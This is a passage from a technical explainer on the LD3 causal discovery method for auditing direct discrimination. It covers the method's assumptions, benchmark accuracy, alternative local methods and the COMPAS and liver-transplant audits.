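Each variable needs at most four tests in lines 3 to 5 and one more in line 8 or line 10, so n variables need at most 5n + 1 tests, including the final one. The six variables in the loan example need at most 31, and Maasch and colleagues counted 29 and 31 in two runs on a benchmark with six variables. A dataset of 20 variables, including X and Y, needs at most 91 tests, while PC starts with 190 pairs to test. The number of tests grows in proportion to the number of variables with LD3, but can grow with the square of that number with LDP.

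But some of LD3's tests need a lot of data. PC starts by fixing nothing and adds variables gradually, while line 8 of LD3 fixes every remaining variable except the one being tested. If 12 variables with two values each remain, line 8 tests each one by fixing X and the other 11, which divides the applicants into up to 4,096 combinations. With a few thousand applicants, most combinations would contain one person or nobody, and the test would detect very little. An auditor with a long list of variables should therefore first remove those that clearly cannot affect the decision.

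### What LD3 assumes

LD3 does not require the auditor to specify a form for the causal effects, such as linearity, although the independence test may. It relies on five other assumptions:

- The Markov condition requires that, once a variable's direct causes are fixed, nothing else helps to predict it except its own effects. Once region, income and loan size are fixed, education does not help to predict the impartial lender's decisions. This condition can fail if the records include only applicants whom a broker passed on, because selection can create associations that no arrow explains.
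- Faithfulness, which PC also requires, means here that no other influence of income, for example, exactly cancels its effect on approval.
- The graph has no cycles. Debt can lower a credit score, which raises the interest rate and adds to the debt. Auditors can usually avoid such a cycle by using only the values recorded when the lender decided.
- Y has no recorded effects, an assumption Maasch and colleagues call A1. The data should not show, for example, whether an applicant opened an account after approval.
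- The data include every parent of Y, which they call A2. This fails if loan officers read reference letters that are missing from the data.

A1 is easy to satisfy when the date of the decision is known, because the auditor can delete everything recorded later. If account opening stayed in the data, LD3 would keep it as a parent, since it remains associated with approval whichever other variables are held fixed. The last test would then compare account holders with each other, and because all of them were approved, the comparison could not reveal any bias.

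A2 is harder to satisfy. If region were missing from the data, the impartial lender would seem to penalise group 1 by 12 points even with income fixed. Leaving out loan size would not matter in the six-variable example, because loan size is unrelated to religion, but it could matter if the data included visits to a religious adviser. Suppose 10% of group 0 see an adviser regardless of loan size, while in group 1, 80% of those who want a large loan see one and 20% of those who want a small loan do. With loan size missing, the visit still predicts approval, so LD3 keeps it as a parent. The impartial lender's approval rate is then 6 points lower for group 1 than for group 0 among people who saw an adviser, and 6 points higher among those who did not, so LD3 would wrongly set the SDC to 1.

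In one simulation, Maasch and colleagues removed single variables from data with a true direct effect of 1.25. Removing either of two confounders that were parents of Y raised the estimated effect to about 1.7, while removing a third gave an estimate of 1.22. When they removed a mediator that was a parent of Y, LD3 kept that mediator's own cause instead, and the estimate remained 1.25. Education could replace income in the same way in the loan example, because religion affects income only through education. A2 is therefore sufficient but not always necessary. LD3 also set the SDC correctly in all the reported runs with a missing confounder, but this is weak evidence of robustness because the graph contained the arrow X → Y, so the runs could not show how often a missing parent causes a false alarm.

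A2 is easiest to defend when a computer program makes the decision and the auditor has a complete list of its inputs. But that list would already show whether the program uses the protected attribute. LD3 is more useful when the auditor has everything the decision-maker saw but does not know which parts affected the decision, as with a recruiter who reads a standard form and never meets the applicants.

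### Why other hidden variables do no harm

LD3 allows hidden variables as long as they are not direct causes of Y. Suppose parents' wealth affects an applicant's education and income, but it is missing from the data and unknown to the lender. It can affect approval only through income, so holding income fixed blocks its effect.

The same reasoning applies to any graph that satisfies A1 and A2. Since Y has no recorded effects, every path from a recorded variable to Y ends with an arrow from one of Y's parents. Fixing that parent blocks the path, even if fixing some other variable opens a collider earlier on the path. Lines 3 to 5 involve only X, Y and the variable under test, so the other variables do not need to be in the data. In the simulation with the direct effect of 1.25, removing any one of three variables that were not parents of Y left the estimate at 1.25.

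This also explains why the returned set is a valid adjustment set for the weighted controlled direct effect (WCDE). Such a set has to block paths through common causes of X and Y, paths through common causes of a mediator and Y, and paths from X to Y through mediators. Every such path enters Y through a parent other than X, and the returned set contains all of those parents, so only the arrow X → Y remains open. If education affected approval directly as well as through income, LD3 would return both education and income, and the direct effect would exclude anything that passes through either.

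The WCDE formula weights the mediators and the confounders separately, but LD3's list does not label which variables are which. The auditor can instead average over the combinations of their values that occur in the data. In the loan example, the biased lender's penalty is the same for every combination, so any weights give −10 points. If the penalty varied, this average could differ from the WCDE.

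Maasch and colleagues advise against skipping the search and fixing every recorded variable, even though the extra variables would not bias the estimate under A1 and A2. In a linear simulation, the variance of the estimate was about 8 to 10 times as high with every variable fixed as with only the parents fixed. Form of address and grandparents' religion, for example, predict religion closely, so fixing them leaves few comparable people of different religions. Without the search, the auditor would also not learn which variables the lender uses.

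### A problem with the final test

Maasch and colleagues state that, with unlimited data, LD3 always sets the SDC correctly if its assumptions hold. The claim is untrue because the final test holds fixed the parents found at line 8 but not the separate causes found at line 10. This error matters if a separate cause also affects a mediator.

Suppose the impartial lender gives 20 points to applicants over 40 instead of to those who want small loans. Half of the applicants are over 40, whatever their religion, and being over 40 makes a high income 30 points more likely. Age is then a separate cause, and income is a collider between education and age. Members of group 1 are less likely to have a degree, so their high earners are more likely to be over 40 (69%, compared with 63% in group 0). With only region and income fixed, the lender seems to favour group 1 by about 1 point.

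Most datasets would be too small to reveal this difference, but more data would make the wrong answer more likely. The proof assumes that blocking the confounding and mediating paths is enough, but fixing income opens another path. Maasch and colleagues draw a graph of this kind elsewhere in the paper to explain why separate causes belong in the adjustment set.

An auditor can correct the error by fixing the whole returned set in the final test. By the Markov condition, Y is independent of X once all of Y's parents are fixed, unless X is one of them. In the example, fixing age as well as region and income removes the false difference.

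Fixing the whole set also helps in the earlier example of two recruiters with opposite biases. If the data record who read each application, LD3 labels the recruiter as a separate cause. The published final test doesn't hold the recruiter fixed, so it finds equal hiring rates for men and women and sets the SDC to 0. The corrected test does hold the recruiter fixed and detects both biases, even though their exact cancellation violates faithfulness. Because of that violation, the example is not a counterexample to the guarantee.

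### How errors affect the result

With limited data, an early test can miss a parent of the decision, and this can lead the final test to a false finding of discrimination. Suppose the line 4 test fails to detect the difference between northern and southern applicants of the same religion. LD3 drops region and does not test it again. The final test then compares groups that mostly live in different regions, so the impartial lender seems to penalise group 1.

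Other mistakes can still leave the returned set correct. With 1,000 applicants, a chi-squared test at the 1% level would detect the association that identifies loan size at line 5 only about 6% of the time. When the test missed it, LD3 would label loan size incorrectly and leave it with the remaining variables, but line 8 could still keep it as a parent.

A weak final test can also miss discrimination. With 500 applicants and the correct parents, a chi-squared test at the 1% level would detect the biased lender's 10-point penalty only about one time in eight. Detecting it four times in five would require about 2,200 applicants. When the SDC is 0, the auditor should therefore also report the estimated direct effect and its margin of error.

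Policies that offset a disadvantage can cause LD3 to make errors that more data will not correct. Suppose southern applicants have lower incomes than northern applicants of the same religion, and the lender gives southern applicants just enough extra points to make up for it. Region and approval are then unrelated among people of the same religion, so LD3 drops region at line 4, although region is a parent of approval. Since most of group 1 live in the south, an impartial lender would then seem to favour group 1 over other people with the same income.

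Effects that cancel each other out violate faithfulness, an assumption that is less plausible when someone has designed a policy to produce equal rates. The auditor should find out whether the decision-maker has such a policy and, if so, keep the variables it uses in the adjustment set whatever the tests show. But unlike PC, LD3 can still detect a direct penalty that offsets an indirect advantage, because it tests the link between X and Y only after conditioning on the other parents of Y it has found.

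### Choosing the test and significance level

The independence test should suit the data. A chi-squared test compares categories, while Fisher's z-test looks for linear associations between normally distributed variables. If a lender preferred medium-sized loans to both small and large ones, Fisher's z-test could miss the association between loan size and approval. When linearity or normality is hard to justify, Maasch and colleagues recommend nonparametric tests, which assume neither but usually need more data to detect the same effect.

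Sorting a continuous variable such as income into categories for a chi-squared test can make its exact value a hidden parent of the decision. Exact income may still differ between the religious groups within each category, and the final test could attribute the effect of that difference to religion. Narrower categories reduce this problem but leave fewer applicants in each.

LD3 uses one significance level throughout. During the search for parents, a strict level makes LD3 more likely to miss some, which can produce a false SDC of 1. In the final test, a strict level makes a false SDC of 0 more likely. An auditor could use a looser level for the search, where keeping an extra variable does little harm if all the true parents are present, and a stricter one for the final test.

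As with PC, the analysis is worth repeating at several significance levels, because reporting only one can hide that the SDC depends on the level chosen. Maasch and colleagues used 0.005, 0.01 and 0.05 in an audit of recidivism data. In an earlier version of their paper, LD3 set the SDC for reoffending within two years to 0 at the strictest level and to 1 at the other two. The estimated direct effect of race stayed close to zero at all three.

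### Why LD3 covers only the direct path

LD3 returns region and income but does not distinguish the confounder (region) from the mediator (income). Both are associated with religion and directly affect approval, so they pass the same tests. For the impartial lender, 12 points of the 18-point gap are a spurious effect from region, and the other 6 are an indirect effect through education and income. If religion instead determined where people live, all 18 points would be indirect. LD3 would return the same list and the same SDC in both cases.

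The auditor can sometimes use timing to separate confounders from mediators, but the set LD3 returns may still lack variables that other measures need. Suppose region affected religion and income, but the lender ignored it. LD3 would correctly drop region because region would not be a parent of approval. If the auditor then used the returned set to estimate the natural indirect effect, they would treat all of the association between religion and income as an effect of religion, when some of it came from region.

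To measure path-specific effects, an auditor also needs to know the arrows among the mediators. In the loan example, LD3 drops education, although someone might object to the path religion → education → income → approval because of unequal schooling. For the delivery company, LD3 could find that distance and driving experience both affect the score, but not that distance affects experience. The auditor would need that arrow to measure the effect of race through distance. Maasch and colleagues list the failure to separate confounders from mediators as a limitation and suggest natural effects for future work. For now, an auditor who wants to measure indirect or spurious effects has to get the rest of the structure from subject knowledge or another discovery method.

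## How accurate LD3 is, and when another local method fits better

LD3's guarantees assume unlimited data, but an auditor may have only a few hundred records. To see how well it works in practice, Maasch and colleagues ran it on simulated data, where they knew the true graph and could count the parents it found and missed.

### Accuracy with perfect and imperfect tests

They first tested LD3 without sampling error. They generated 90 random graphs with 5 to 500 variables, chose X and Y at random, and took the answer to every independence question from the true graph. LD3 found every parent of Y and returned nothing else, which confirms that the search for parents works as designed. But the scores cover only the list of parents, so the flaw in the final test would not affect them.

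The next tests used SANGIOVESE, a linear model of grape growing in Tuscany, with pH as X and grape weight as Y. Maasch and colleagues drew ten datasets at each of three sizes and scored each method in three ways. Precision is the share of returned variables that are true parents, recall is the share of true parents returned, and F1 combines the two:

F1 = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall)

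LD3's competitors included its predecessor LDP and two other local methods, MB-by-MB and LDECC. The rest learn the whole graph: PC, DirectLiNGAM (a version of LiNGAM) and NOTEARS, which searches for the best-fitting linear graph by numerical optimisation. Each cell gives F1, with precision and recall in brackets:

| Method | 250 samples | 500 samples | 1,000 samples |
|---|---|---|---|
| LD3 | 0.70 (1.00, 0.55) | 0.84 (1.00, 0.74) | 0.97 (1.00, 0.95) |
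| LDP | 0.76 (0.94, 0.64) | 0.77 (0.94, 0.66) | 0.95 (0.99, 0.92) |
| NOTEARS | 0.79 (0.91, 0.70) | 0.78 (0.95, 0.66) | 0.79 (1.00, 0.65) |
| DirectLiNGAM | 0.56 (0.85, 0.48) | 0.42 (0.43, 0.41) | 0.56 (0.66, 0.54) |
| MB-by-MB | 0.50 (0.90, 0.35) | 0.55 (0.98, 0.39) | 0.63 (1.00, 0.46) |
| LDECC | 0.47 (0.90, 0.32) | 0.60 (0.98, 0.45) | 0.57 (1.00, 0.41) |
| PC | 0.51 (0.90, 0.36) | 0.47 (1.00, 0.32) | 0.33 (0.80, 0.21) |

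(The paper gives LD3's last F1 as 0.99, but its precision and recall imply 0.97, which is also the midpoint of the reported confidence interval.)

LD3 never returned a false parent. With 250 samples, however, it missed 45% of the true ones, and both LDP and NOTEARS did better overall. LD3 did best at 500 samples. At 1,000 it did slightly better than LDP, but their confidence intervals overlapped.

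Part of the gap between LD3 and PC comes from the scoring. PC often finds a link without being able to direct it, and here a variable counted as a parent only if it was one in every graph of PC's equivalence class. An auditor who knows that the decision Y came last can direct all of Y's links into Y. LD3 assumes this order, and Maasch and colleagues also relied on it when they adapted LDP to find parents, but the other methods did not have this information.

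On a second benchmark, the SACHS protein network, PC's F1 was 0 if undirected links counted as misses and 1 if they counted as parents, even with perfect independence answers. When they counted as parents, LDECC had an F1 of 1.00 at every sample size from 5,000 to 20,000, while LD3's ranged from 0.96 to 1.00. LD3's advantage was speed, since it needed 37 tests, compared with more than 500 for LDECC and more than 700 for PC. But even PC finished in under three seconds, so speed would hardly matter to an auditor with so few variables.

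### What a missed parent does to an audit

F1 treats all missed parents alike, but their effects on an audit can differ greatly. In the loan example, the true parents are region, income and loan size. Suppose LD3 finds two of the three and returns nothing false. Its precision is 1, its recall is 0.67 and its F1 is 0.8, whichever parent it misses. The impartial lender's apparent penalty for group 1 depends on which one it is:

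| Missed parent | Apparent penalty |
|---|---|
| Loan size | 0 points |
| Income | 6 points |
| Region | 12 points |

A missed parent can also hide discrimination. Suppose a lender adds 20 points for living in the south and deducts 12 from everyone in group 1. Since 80% of group 1 live in the south, compared with 20% of group 0, the regional bonus gives group 1 an average advantage of 12 points. If LD3 misses region, this advantage cancels the penalty, and the final test finds no direct effect.

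High precision is therefore not very reassuring in an audit, because a missing variable can reverse the verdict, while an extra one usually reduces statistical power somewhat. An auditor with a few hundred records should add any factors named in the lender's written policy to the adjustment set, even if LD3 does not return them.

### Why PC scored zero on ASIA

In ASIA, a small artificial network about lung disease, the parents of breathlessness are bronchitis and "either", which records whether a patient has tuberculosis or lung cancer. PC identified these parents correctly when given the true result of every independence test, but its F1 was zero when it ran the tests on data from 2,500, 5,000 or 10,000 simulated patients.

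The likely reason is that tuberculosis and lung cancer completely determine "either". Among patients with the same status for both diseases, "either" never varies, so no test can show that it still predicts breathlessness. PC treats this as independence and can remove a true link, which then affects how it directs other links. The perfect answers avoided this problem because they came from the graph, which contains the link. According to the benchmark's documentation, standard algorithms cannot recover the network for this reason.

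LD3 had a perfect score when "either" was the protected attribute, because it did not have to find "either" among the candidates. It did less well when the protected attribute was the patient's X-ray result, which does not affect breathlessness. There were two parents to find, and LD3's recall was 0.70 with 2,500 patients and 0.85 with the larger samples, so it missed one parent in about 60% of runs with 2,500 patients and 30% with the larger samples. The missing parent was probably "either", because line 8 of the algorithm can hold tuberculosis and lung cancer fixed while testing it. Without "either" in the adjustment set, the X-ray result would still predict breathlessness, and LD3 could wrongly report a direct effect.

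Audit data often contain variables calculated from other variables. For example, a lender's file may list debt, income and the ratio between them. The auditor should remove the ratio before running LD3, since debt and income determine it. If the file has only the ratio, the auditor should keep it.

### When a direct cause is hidden

In the earlier simulation, where the true direct effect was 1.25, hiding either of two direct causes of Y raised the estimate to about 1.7. The confidence intervals were narrow. One ran from 1.66 to 1.75, so an auditor could not have detected the error from that interval.

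Every run included the arrow from X to Y, so none could produce a false alarm, but the size of the error suggests that one could occur without the arrow. In a linear model, leaving out a given confounder shifts the estimate by the same amount whatever the true effect is, as long as the other adjustment variables stay the same. If the true effect were zero, the auditor would therefore estimate about 0.45 and probably report direct discrimination.

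When no variables were hidden, Maasch and colleagues simulated the same 18-variable graph both with and without a direct effect. SDC accuracy approached 100% in both cases as the sample grew. The evidence that LD3 avoids false alarms is therefore limited to data with no hidden variables.

The list of variables LD3 returns may show signs of a hidden confounder that the estimate does not. When one of the two harmful confounders was hidden, LD3 still found all the remaining parents, but about a third of the variables it returned were not parents. Such variables can stand in for the hidden cause. If region were missing from the loan data, for example, LD3 might return the applicant's dialect. If the list includes a variable that the decision-maker never saw, an auditor should look for a missing direct cause before trusting the SDC.

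### The cost of adjusting for every variable

Maasch and colleagues measured in two simulations how much precision an auditor loses by skipping LD3 and holding every variable fixed:

| Simulation | Samples | Variance, every variable fixed | Variance, only parents fixed | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Linear | 100 | 7.79 | 0.83 | 9.4 |
| Linear | 1,000 | 8.27 | 0.86 | 9.6 |
| Linear | 10,000 | 9.04 | 1.16 | 7.8 |
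| Nonlinear | 500 | 0.052 | 0.004 | About 13 |
| Nonlinear | 1,000 | 0.038 | 0.003 | About 13 |

A ninefold increase in variance makes the margin of error three times as wide, about what it would be with one-ninth of the records. In the nonlinear simulation, estimates that used LD3's list were as stable as those that used the true parents.

The variance in the linear results rose slightly between 100 and 10,000 samples, although it should fall about a hundredfold if the model is fixed. The runs may have differed in something besides sampling, such as the strengths of the simulated effects, so the ratios are only a rough guide.

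In the nonlinear simulation, fixing variables beyond the parents also biased the estimates, which is a worse problem than wide margins. With 1,000 samples, the average estimate over 100 runs was 0.35 with only the parents fixed and −0.01 with every variable fixed, a difference too large to be due to chance. The extra variables formed a valid adjustment set, but they may have predicted X so well that few comparable cases remained. An auditor who fixed every variable could have missed the direct effect.

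LD3 can also cut a long list of candidate variables to a few. On ECOLI, a benchmark with 44 candidates, it returned exactly the two true parents from 1,000 samples. On ANDES, which has 221 candidates, it returned between four and five on average. Its recall there was 0.91 even with 50,000 samples, so some runs still missed a parent.

### Other ways to find the direct causes

These results all come from the team that designed LD3. *Local Causal Discovery for Statistically Efficient Causal Inference* (Schubert, Claassen and Magliacane, 2026) compares LDP, LDECC and MB-by-MB on its own data but doesn't include LD3. It shows weaknesses in related methods, but it doesn't independently test LD3's accuracy.

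MB-by-MB builds the graph outward from one variable, starting with that variable's Markov blanket (its parents, its children and the children's other parents). It works out the links inside the blanket, then moves to neighbouring variables until it has directed as many of the first variable's links as the data allow. LDECC (local discovery using eager collider checks) also starts from a Markov blanket, but then runs tests in an order similar to PC's and uses colliders to direct links early. Both methods return an equivalence class, and both assume that no hidden variable affects two of the recorded ones.

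Schubert and colleagues found two faults in LDECC. It can mistake two variables for neighbours when they only share a child, and it can leave a link undirected when the data could be used to determine its direction. Neither fault should matter if the auditor starts the search from a decision that comes after all the other recorded variables, because the decision then has no recorded children and every link to it must point into it.

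For the same reason, the Markov blanket of such a decision consists only of its direct causes. Under LD3's assumptions, X belongs to the blanket exactly when X directly affects the decision, so an auditor can check LD3's result with any algorithm that finds Markov blankets. Like LD3, this check allows hidden variables that do not directly affect the decision, and it avoids the flaw in LD3's published final test.

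Grow-Shrink would be more informative for this check than Total-Conditioning, because it does not start by fixing all the other variables. Schubert and colleagues mainly used Grow-Shrink, which adds variables to the blanket one at a time and then removes any that are no longer needed. They also tried Total-Conditioning, which tests each pair of variables with all the others fixed, but in their method it failed to recover the right adjustment sets from binary data. Line 8 of LD3 uses a similar test on the variables that remain at that stage, so it may have the same difficulty with long lists of categorical variables.

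### Methods that measure the total effect

Several other local methods look for the variables needed to estimate the total effect of X on Y, while LD3 looks for those needed to estimate the direct effect. For the impartial lender in the loan example, the total effect of belonging to group 1 is −6 points, because religion affects education and income, but the direct effect is zero. A method for total effects has to leave income out of the adjustment set, while LD3 has to include it. An auditor who used a total-effect method to look for direct discrimination would wrongly accuse this lender.

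Maasch et al. designed LDP, one such method, to separate confounders from the other groups of variables and return a valid adjustment set. To find direct causes with it, as in the SANGIOVESE comparison, the user has to add a step that removes variables unrelated to Y once the others are fixed. Schubert and colleagues show that LDP may report an effect as unidentifiable when it is identifiable and equal to zero. This would be a nuisance in an audit, where zero is often the most important result.

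Schubert and colleagues' own method, LOAD (local optimal adjustments discovery), looks for the adjustment set that gives the most precise estimate of the total effect. It works in four steps:

1. Find out which of the two chosen variables causes the other, if the data can show this.
2. Check whether the data determine the size of the effect.
3. Find every variable that X might affect and set it aside, apart from Y.
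4. Find the parents of Y among the remaining variables.

For the loan data, step 3 would set aside education, income and form of address, and step 4 would return region and loan size. Adjusting for region removes confounding. Loan size is unrelated to religion, but adjusting for it makes the estimate more precise by removing some of the variation in approvals.

If LOAD cannot identify the effect, it returns several possible adjustment sets. In the earlier example where the link between religion and district has no clear direction, one set is empty and gives an effect of 24 points, while the other contains district and gives zero.

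LOAD worked best on linear data. In simulations with 10,000 samples, it recovered the best adjustment set almost perfectly. All the methods struggled with binary data, which are common in audits, and PC did better than LOAD there. On a binary version of ANDES, LOAD's F1 was only 0.05, although its estimated effects were closer to the truth than those of the other methods. An imperfect adjustment set can still give a good estimate, because many different sets are valid for the same total effect. (This F1 is not comparable with LD3's 0.95 on ANDES, since LD3 was looking for a different set of variables.)

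LOAD also assumes that the data include every common cause. Liu, Li and colleagues (2026) dropped this assumption in *Local Covariate Selection for Average Causal Effect Estimation*. They proved that if any valid adjustment set for the total effect exists among the recorded variables, at least one lies within the Markov blanket of X. Their method, LCS, therefore searches only there.

LCS's main rule uses a variable S to test a possible adjustment set. If S predicts Y with the set fixed, but not once X is fixed too, then S is connected to Y only through X, and the set is valid. The set must contain nothing that X might affect, and S cannot be an effect of X. In the loan example, S could be grandparents' religion. Among applicants from the same region, it predicts approval because it affects the applicant's religion. Once the applicant's religion is also fixed, it no longer predicts approval,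 so region is a valid adjustment set. Other rules cover cases where no suitable S exists or where X has no effect on Y. LCS can also return the result that the data do not determine the effect.

Liu and colleagues compare what LCS and earlier local methods can guarantee. LDP can fail to return an adjustment set even when one exists. Two others, CEELS and LSAS, assume that X does not affect any other variables. This makes them a poor choice for most audits of race or sex, which can influence education, income, address and almost everything else in an applicant's file.

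Hidden variables are easier to allow for when estimating total effects than direct ones. In the certificate example, the hidden skill produced a false direct effect, but the total effect was correctly zero without any adjustment. LCS can handle some hidden causes that would produce errors in LD3 because it does not have to separate direct from indirect effects. For the same reason, it cannot distinguish an employer who responds to sex from one who responds only to qualifications that sex has influenced.

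### Choosing a method

The choice depends first on which effect the auditor wants to measure, and then on what the data leave out:

| What the auditor wants to know | What the data include | Suitable method |
|---|---|---|
| Whether the decision responds directly to X | Every direct cause, and nothing later than the decision | LD3, with all returned variables fixed in the final test and a Markov blanket search as a check |
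| The same, with only a few hundred records | As above | LD3 and LDP together, plus any factors named in the written policy |
| The same, when some variables may come after the decision | Every common cause | MB-by-MB, started from the decision |
| The same, when a direct cause is missing | Not every direct cause | None of these methods; use bounds or sensitivity analysis |
| The total effect of X | Every common cause | LOAD |
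| The total effect of X, with possible hidden causes | Not every common cause | LCS |
| The effect along chosen paths | The mediators on those paths | None of these methods alone; the auditor also needs the arrows among the mediators |

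## Reading two LD3 audits: recidivism scores and liver transplants

Maasch and colleagues applied LD3 to COMPAS, the recidivism score used in Florida, and to the US waiting list for donated livers. They reported a direct effect of race on the scores and of sex on transplants. But both datasets lack variables that directly affect the outcome, so neither result shows that anyone responded to race or sex itself.

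### Race and the COMPAS score

The records come from the news organisation ProPublica and cover 6,150 defendants in Broward County, 3,696 of them Black and 2,454 white. The outcome is the general recidivism score, which ranks defendants by decile from 1 (lowest risk) to 10 (highest). Black defendants average 5.37 and white defendants 3.74, a gap of 1.63 deciles.

LD3 had seven candidate variables: age, sex, prior offences, the degree of the charge and three counts of juvenile offences. Black defendants were five years younger on average and had 4.4 prior offences, compared with 2.6 for white defendants, so a score that uses age and criminal record would produce some gap even if it ignored race. Maasch and colleagues ran three methods at three significance levels:

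| Method | Significance level | Variables held fixed | Remaining gap (deciles) |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | | None | 1.63 |
| LD3 | 0.005 and 0.01 | Age, prior offences, charge degree, juvenile felonies | 0.69 and 0.70 |
| LD3 | 0.05 | The same, plus sex and juvenile misdemeanours | 0.66 |
| PC | All three | Age, prior offences | 0.71 |
| LDECC | 0.005 and 0.01 | Age, prior offences | 0.71 |
| LDECC | 0.05 | Charge degree | 1.56 |

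The SDC was 1 in all nine runs. Age and prior offences account for most of the reduction in the gap, and the other variables LD3 found reduce it only slightly further. Without those two variables, LDECC's result was 1.56. Charge degree explains little of the gap because the share of defendants facing felony charges was similar for Black (69%) and white (60%) defendants.

COMPAS's developer states that the score takes criminal history and juvenile delinquency into account. LD3 found a juvenile variable at every level, while PC and LDECC never did, which is a point in favour of LD3's search. The three methods agreed about race, but this is weak evidence because they all used the same records. If the score depends on something missing from those records, all three can be wrong in the same way.

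### What "direct" means when race is not an input

The documentation shows that much is missing. *The age of secrecy and unfairness in recidivism prediction* (Rudin, Wang and Coker, 2018) describes how the developer calculates the score. The software combines 137 variables from a questionnaire into subscales, then adds up the weighted subscales, the defendant's current age and their age at first arrest. Race is not one of the listed inputs.

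Rudin and colleagues checked how many of the questionnaire items behind each subscale they could reconstruct from ProPublica's data and local court records. For the general score, the figures are:

| Subscale | Questionnaire items | Items available |
|---|---|---|
| Criminal involvement | 4 | 4 |
| Vocational and educational problems | 12 | 0 |
| Substance abuse | 10 | 0 |

Twenty-two of the 26 items are missing, and age at first arrest is not among LD3's seven candidates either. The data therefore violate LD3's assumption A2.

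A score that ignored race could therefore easily get an SDC of 1. One question asks how hard it is for the defendant to get a job that pays above the minimum wage. Suppose that answering "very hard" adds two deciles, and that Black defendants give this answer 35 percentage points more often than white defendants with the same recorded history. That question alone would produce a gap of 0.7 deciles, as large as the one LD3 found. Several questions with smaller effects could together produce the same gap.

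Whether the SDC would then be wrong depends on why the answers differ. If employers discriminate against Black applicants, race affects the score through job prospects, and an SDC of 1 is correct for a graph that omits job prospects. If race and job prospects only share a cause, an SDC of 1 is a false positive. The software does not use race in either case.

"Direct" in this audit therefore means only that the effect does not pass through the variables held fixed. Maasch and colleagues' main finding is that the observed variables do not fully explain the effect of race, and they note that unobserved variables may explain some of it. In an earlier version, they added that ProPublica's data alone cannot settle the matter. The documentation shows that direct causes are missing from the data, but not how much of the 0.7 deciles they explain.

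### Age bands and recording errors

The audit also used ProPublica's age categories instead of exact ages, and the middle category runs from 25 to 45.

To estimate how much this could matter, Rudin and colleagues looked at the lowest raw score at each age, before conversion to deciles. The people with these scores often had no criminal history and were first arrested at their current age, so age should account for almost all of their score. If the score depended linearly on age, as claimed in the documentation, the lowest scores would lie on a straight line. Instead, they follow a curve that falls by 0.056 points a year up to age 33, by 0.032 up to age 50 and by 0.021 after that.

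On this curve, a 25-year-old scores 0.82 points higher than a 45-year-old with the same answers. That is nearly half the difference between an 18-year-old and a 70-year-old, yet the 25-year-old and the 45-year-old are in the same age category. If Black defendants in that category are younger on average, part of the effect of age will look like an effect of race.

After subtracting the curve from the scores, Rudin and colleagues concluded that COMPAS "does not necessarily depend on race". ProPublica had found an effect of race using a model that assumed age had a linear effect. The newer analysis shows that a plausible race-blind score could fit the data. It doesn't prove that COMPAS ignores race, because it rests on assumptions about the missing answers that only the developer could check.

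Rudin and colleagues also found defendants with long criminal histories and surprisingly low scores, which may reflect data-entry errors. If the recorded number of prior offences differs from the number the software used, holding the recorded number fixed removes only part of the influence of prior offences on the score. The auditor could avoid all of these problems by obtaining the full questionnaires and repeating the analysis with exact ages, or by getting access to the software and changing one input at a time.

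### When the SDC and the estimated effect disagree

Maasch and colleagues also examined whether defendants actually reoffended within two years. In the data, 51% of Black defendants and 39% of white defendants did, a gap of 12 percentage points. The earlier version's appendix gives these results:

| Method | Level | Variables held fixed | SDC | Direct effect of race, with 95% interval (points) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
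| LD3 | 0.005 | Age, sex, charge degree, prior offences | 0 | 0.3 (−2.8 to 3.3) |
| LD3 | 0.01 | The same, plus juvenile misdemeanours | 1 | 0.7 (−2.4 to 3.7) |
| LD3 | 0.05 | The same, plus juvenile felonies | 1 | 0.5 (−2.6 to 3.5) |
| PC | 0.005 | Prior offences | 1 | 5.8 (2.9 to 8.8) |
| PC | 0.01 | Prior offences | 1 | 5.9 (2.9 to 8.9) |
| PC | 0.05 | Age, sex, prior offences | 1 | 0.4 (−2.6 to 3.4) |
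| LDECC | 0.005 | Age, prior offences | 0 | 1.2 (−1.8 to 4.2) |
| LDECC | 0.01 | Age, sex, prior offences | 1 | 0.6 (−2.4 to 3.6) |
| LDECC | 0.05 | Age, sex | 1 | 8.2 (5.2 to 11.3) |

The estimated effect depends mainly on whether a method holds both age and prior offences fixed. With both fixed, the estimate is about 1 point or less. Leaving out age raises it to about 6 points, and leaving out prior offences raises it to about 8.

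At the two looser levels, LD3's SDC is 1, which indicates a direct effect, but the estimated effect is indistinguishable from zero (p = 0.68 and 0.77). Maasch and colleagues describe the result for reoffending as stable in the main text of the published paper, but they mean only the estimated effect. At the 0.05 level, an auditor would reach opposite conclusions about whether there was a direct effect depending on which of the two outputs they reported.

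There are several possible reasons for the disagreement:

- Opposite effects in different subgroups may cancel out in the WCDE but still show up in the test behind the SDC.
- The chi-squared test may be unreliable, because prior offences take many values and some groups contain only a few people.
- The two outputs may not hold the same variables fixed, because the published final test leaves out separate causes.
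- The result may be due to chance. At the 0.05 level, even a reliable test gives a false alarm one time in 20.

The auditor should first repeat the final test with the whole list held fixed and report its p-value, since an SDC of 0 or 1 doesn't show whether the result was close. If the disagreement remains, the auditor should then estimate the effect in a few subgroups chosen in advance. Until then, the auditor should report that the test detected an association at two of three levels and that the estimated average effect was close to zero, with intervals from about −3 to +4 points. The auditor should not state that race has a direct effect on reoffending, or that it has none.

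The analysis may also be missing a direct cause of reoffending. Maasch and colleagues left the COMPAS score out of the candidate causes, although the score comes before any reoffending. If a high score leads a judge to keep someone in jail, that person has less opportunity to reoffend.

### Sex and liver transplants

The second audit uses national records of adults who were waiting for a whole liver from a deceased donor or had received one. The records cover 21,101 patients for 2017–2019 and 22,807 for 2020–2022. X is the patient's sex, Y is whether the patient received a transplant, and the audit considers 16 candidate variables.

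One of these is the MELD score (model for end-stage liver disease), which uses blood tests to estimate how urgently a patient needs a liver. The allocation policy ranks patients by urgency, location and compatibility with the donor. Some patients, including many with liver cancer, receive exception points because the blood tests understate their need.

LD3 set the SDC to 1 in all four runs. It always returned exception status, diagnosis, education, ethnicity, age, MELD score, region and weight. It added exception type in 2017–2019 and payment method in 2020–2022, and it returned blood type in only one run. Maasch and colleagues estimated these direct effects of sex, in percentage points:

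| Period | Level | LD3 | PC | LDECC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2017–2019 | 0.01 | 3.3 | 4.6 | 4.9 |
| 2017–2019 | 0.05 | 2.5 | 4.9 | 4.8 |
| 2020–2022 | 0.01 | 3.2 | 3.7 | 3.2 |
| 2020–2022 | 0.05 | 3.2 | 2.8 | 3.2 |

Without adjustment, the gap is 4.9 points. This figure appears to be for 2017–2019, because PC found no variables to hold fixed in that period at the 0.05 level and gave the same estimate and interval. LD3's variables therefore explain between a third and a half of the gap in the first period. The share for the second period is unknown without an unadjusted figure for that period.

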